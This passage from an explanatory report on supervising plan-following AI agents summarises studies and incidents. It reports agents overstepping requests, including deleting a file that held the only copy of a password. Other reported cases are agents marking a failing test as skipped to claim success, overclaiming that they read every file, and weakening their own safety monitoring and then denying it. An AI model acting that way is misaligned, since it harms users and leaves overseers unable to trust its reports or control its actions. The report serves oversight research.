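| Web tasks (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |

Agents were much less likely to keep to longer plans. On Mind2Web, Qwen kept to 32% of plans with four or five steps, but only 4% of plans with more than ten. The models tested were fairly small open models, so the strongest agents may do better.

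The percentages are also rough. Two people judged whether the agent kept to its plan in 100 of the household runs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). The checker agreed with each of them about as well. If people with a complete record can't reliably agree, a supervisor watching live will probably struggle to judge this too.

Vague wording may be part of the problem, but there seems to be no direct measurement of how many steps are too vague to check. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) tests how well agents carry out vague steps. The researchers reworded about a tenth of the steps that used tools, so that "Search for files matching pattern" became "Find relevant files". A standard agent's success rate fell from 69% to 65%, which is within the margin of error, and their own method's fell from 80% to 72%.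 These results don't show how well people can check vague steps.

Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 attempts by four models to fix software bugs, most of them with a plan in the agent's standing instructions. The usual plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. For two other models, successful attempts followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. But in some cases, a model that followed the plan wrote a faulty test and kept failing it, while the same model without a plan skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues suspect the model may have seen some of those fixes in training.

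An agent can also follow a bad plan exactly. In an example from *PACT* (2026), a model had to turn on location access on a phone. It misread a switch that was already on, planned to click it, and did so.

Neither of the two large experiments used plans that a person had approved, so the closest evidence comes from complaints. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identified 6,623 failures in Reddit posts about agents. In 11.5% of them, the agent departed from an agreed or expected course, and in 10.3% it reported actions it had not taken. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often either failure happens. In the paper's survey of 73 experienced users, the kinds of failure rated more severe were also rated harder to notice, so users may miss the worst cases.

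### Actions that no step mentions

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 500 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, and recorded actions that went beyond the request. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5% to 28% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%.

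In one set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17% of runs when the request didn't. Qu and colleagues see this mainly as a problem for test design, because an agent given a list of limits doesn't have to work them out for itself. For a supervisor the result is encouraging, because a plan that lists what the agent may change could prevent some side effects.

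Coding agents can make unrequested changes that a test of the finished work often won't reveal. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and created scripts nobody had asked for in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. These are the highest rates among the agents tested, and most of the extra scripts may have been harmless.

### Can the supervisor rely on the agent's own account?

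In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files and describe what they had covered. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, it explicitly claimed to have read everything. If reports that didn't mention the unread files are also counted, 80% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

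Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues chose large, demanding reviews, so agents may report simpler work more accurately.

Agents can also understate their progress during a task. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), customer-service agents labelled their messages with the stage the task had reached, and the researchers checked the labels against the state of the simulated system. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90% of the time before they acted and about 88% of the time at the end, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. Most of the wrong labels named an earlier stage. The newer GPT-6 Astra made no mid-task errors once the researchers had stripped out some formatting, but it recognised completed tasks only 48% of the time.

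Underreporting progress wastes time, but it is usually safer than stopping early. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that declared an internet fault fixed although the connection ran at 27.5 megabits per second and the task required at least 200.

Having another AI model read the agent's final message may not help much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that language models used as judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. On a set of tasks involving personal apps, in 76% of the failures by agents that signalled completion, the agent claimed success but the data showed otherwise.

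The supervisor might instead read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Researchers test whether such reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) both report that models mentioned the hint in under 20% of cases. Training that rewarded correct answers made models mention the hint more often at first, but soon stopped helping. Reading the reasoning can therefore reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

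Results vary with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that reasoning models were more faithful than other models, and that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. There seems to be no comparable faithfulness rate for the reasons agents give during long tasks, which is what a supervisor would most like to know.

### Making deviation visible

To make an agent's deviations as visible as an aircraft's drift from its slot marker, each step needs an end state that software can test. The software also has to examine the files or the database directly, without relying on the agent's report. The programmer in the discount example could ask for these tests:

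| Step | Test of the end state |
|---|---|
| 1. Write a test that reproduces the bug | The new test fails on the original code |
| 2. Correct the calculation | The new test passes |
| 3. Run the existing tests | All 240 run and pass |
| 4. Delete temporary files | No file ending in ".tmp" remains |

Suppose the new calculation rounds prices differently, and an existing test now fails. The agent marks that test to be skipped and reports that everything passes. The checking software counts 239 passes instead of 240 and stops the agent before step 4. One complaint that Mittal and colleagues collected describes an agent using the same trick.

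The programmer restores the test, and the agent corrects the rounding. In step 4, the agent deletes the temporary files and also an old settings file that holds the only copy of a database password. No ".tmp" file remains, so the test passes and nobody notices the mistake. Three of the four products that Qu and colleagues tested deleted a file like this in a similar clean-up task.

Another test could catch the deletion by comparing every file the agent changed with what the plan allows. But the file would already be gone, possibly permanently, so the agent should work on a copy until the tests pass. The test would also have to ignore harmless scratch files, or the programmer would get so many warnings that they might stop reading them.

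The supervisor also needs checks that the agent can't edit, because an agent that can edit a test can make it pass. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one of the agents then denied it, according to an ABC report in The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Tests of end states can't show whether the supervisor would accept a new method. If the agent edits customers' orders to correct the discounts, the test for step 2 might still pass. The software should therefore request approval again when the plan changes. Plover, built by Venkatesan and colleagues, does this, and it can also detect that the agent is making no progress and propose a recovery step. One of Plover's designers made the corrections during its evaluation, so the evaluation couldn't show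 whether ordinary users would spot a bad revision.

Asking the supervisor about every change would bring back approval fatigue. In Oota and colleagues' experiment, a prompt at each departure from the plan would have interrupted between 32% and 88% of runs. A more practical rule would be to prompt only when a change affects a step's end state or what the agent may touch.

Ordinary software can instead control the order of the steps, which makes an agent's plan more like Mallard's. Oota and colleagues tested several versions of this. On the household tasks, DeepSeek succeeded in 48% of runs when it only had the plan in its input, 56% when software made it follow a fixed plan, and 84% when software divided the task into smaller goals and assigned them in turn. Another version reached 92%, but some of that gain came from trying several plans and keeping the best result. On software bugs, the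 best version raised DeepSeek's success rate only from 36% to 44%.

Controlling the order of the steps doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the plan. In the version that reached 84%, the agent completed every planned step in only 37% of tasks before reaching its action limit. Many tasks evidently succeeded without all the steps, so a supervisor who watched only the checklist would have thought those tasks were unfinished.

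Repeating the plan is a simpler aid. When Liu and colleagues put the plan back into each model's input every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan noticeably more closely.

Wang and colleagues compared two rules for ending a task. Agents that had to label their progress, and stopped according to those labels, had a completion rate 13 percentage points lower than agents that stopped when they were no longer using their tools. Neither rule used the measured state of the task, so the comparison shows that relying on the agent's report lowered the completion rate, but not how much a direct check would raise it.
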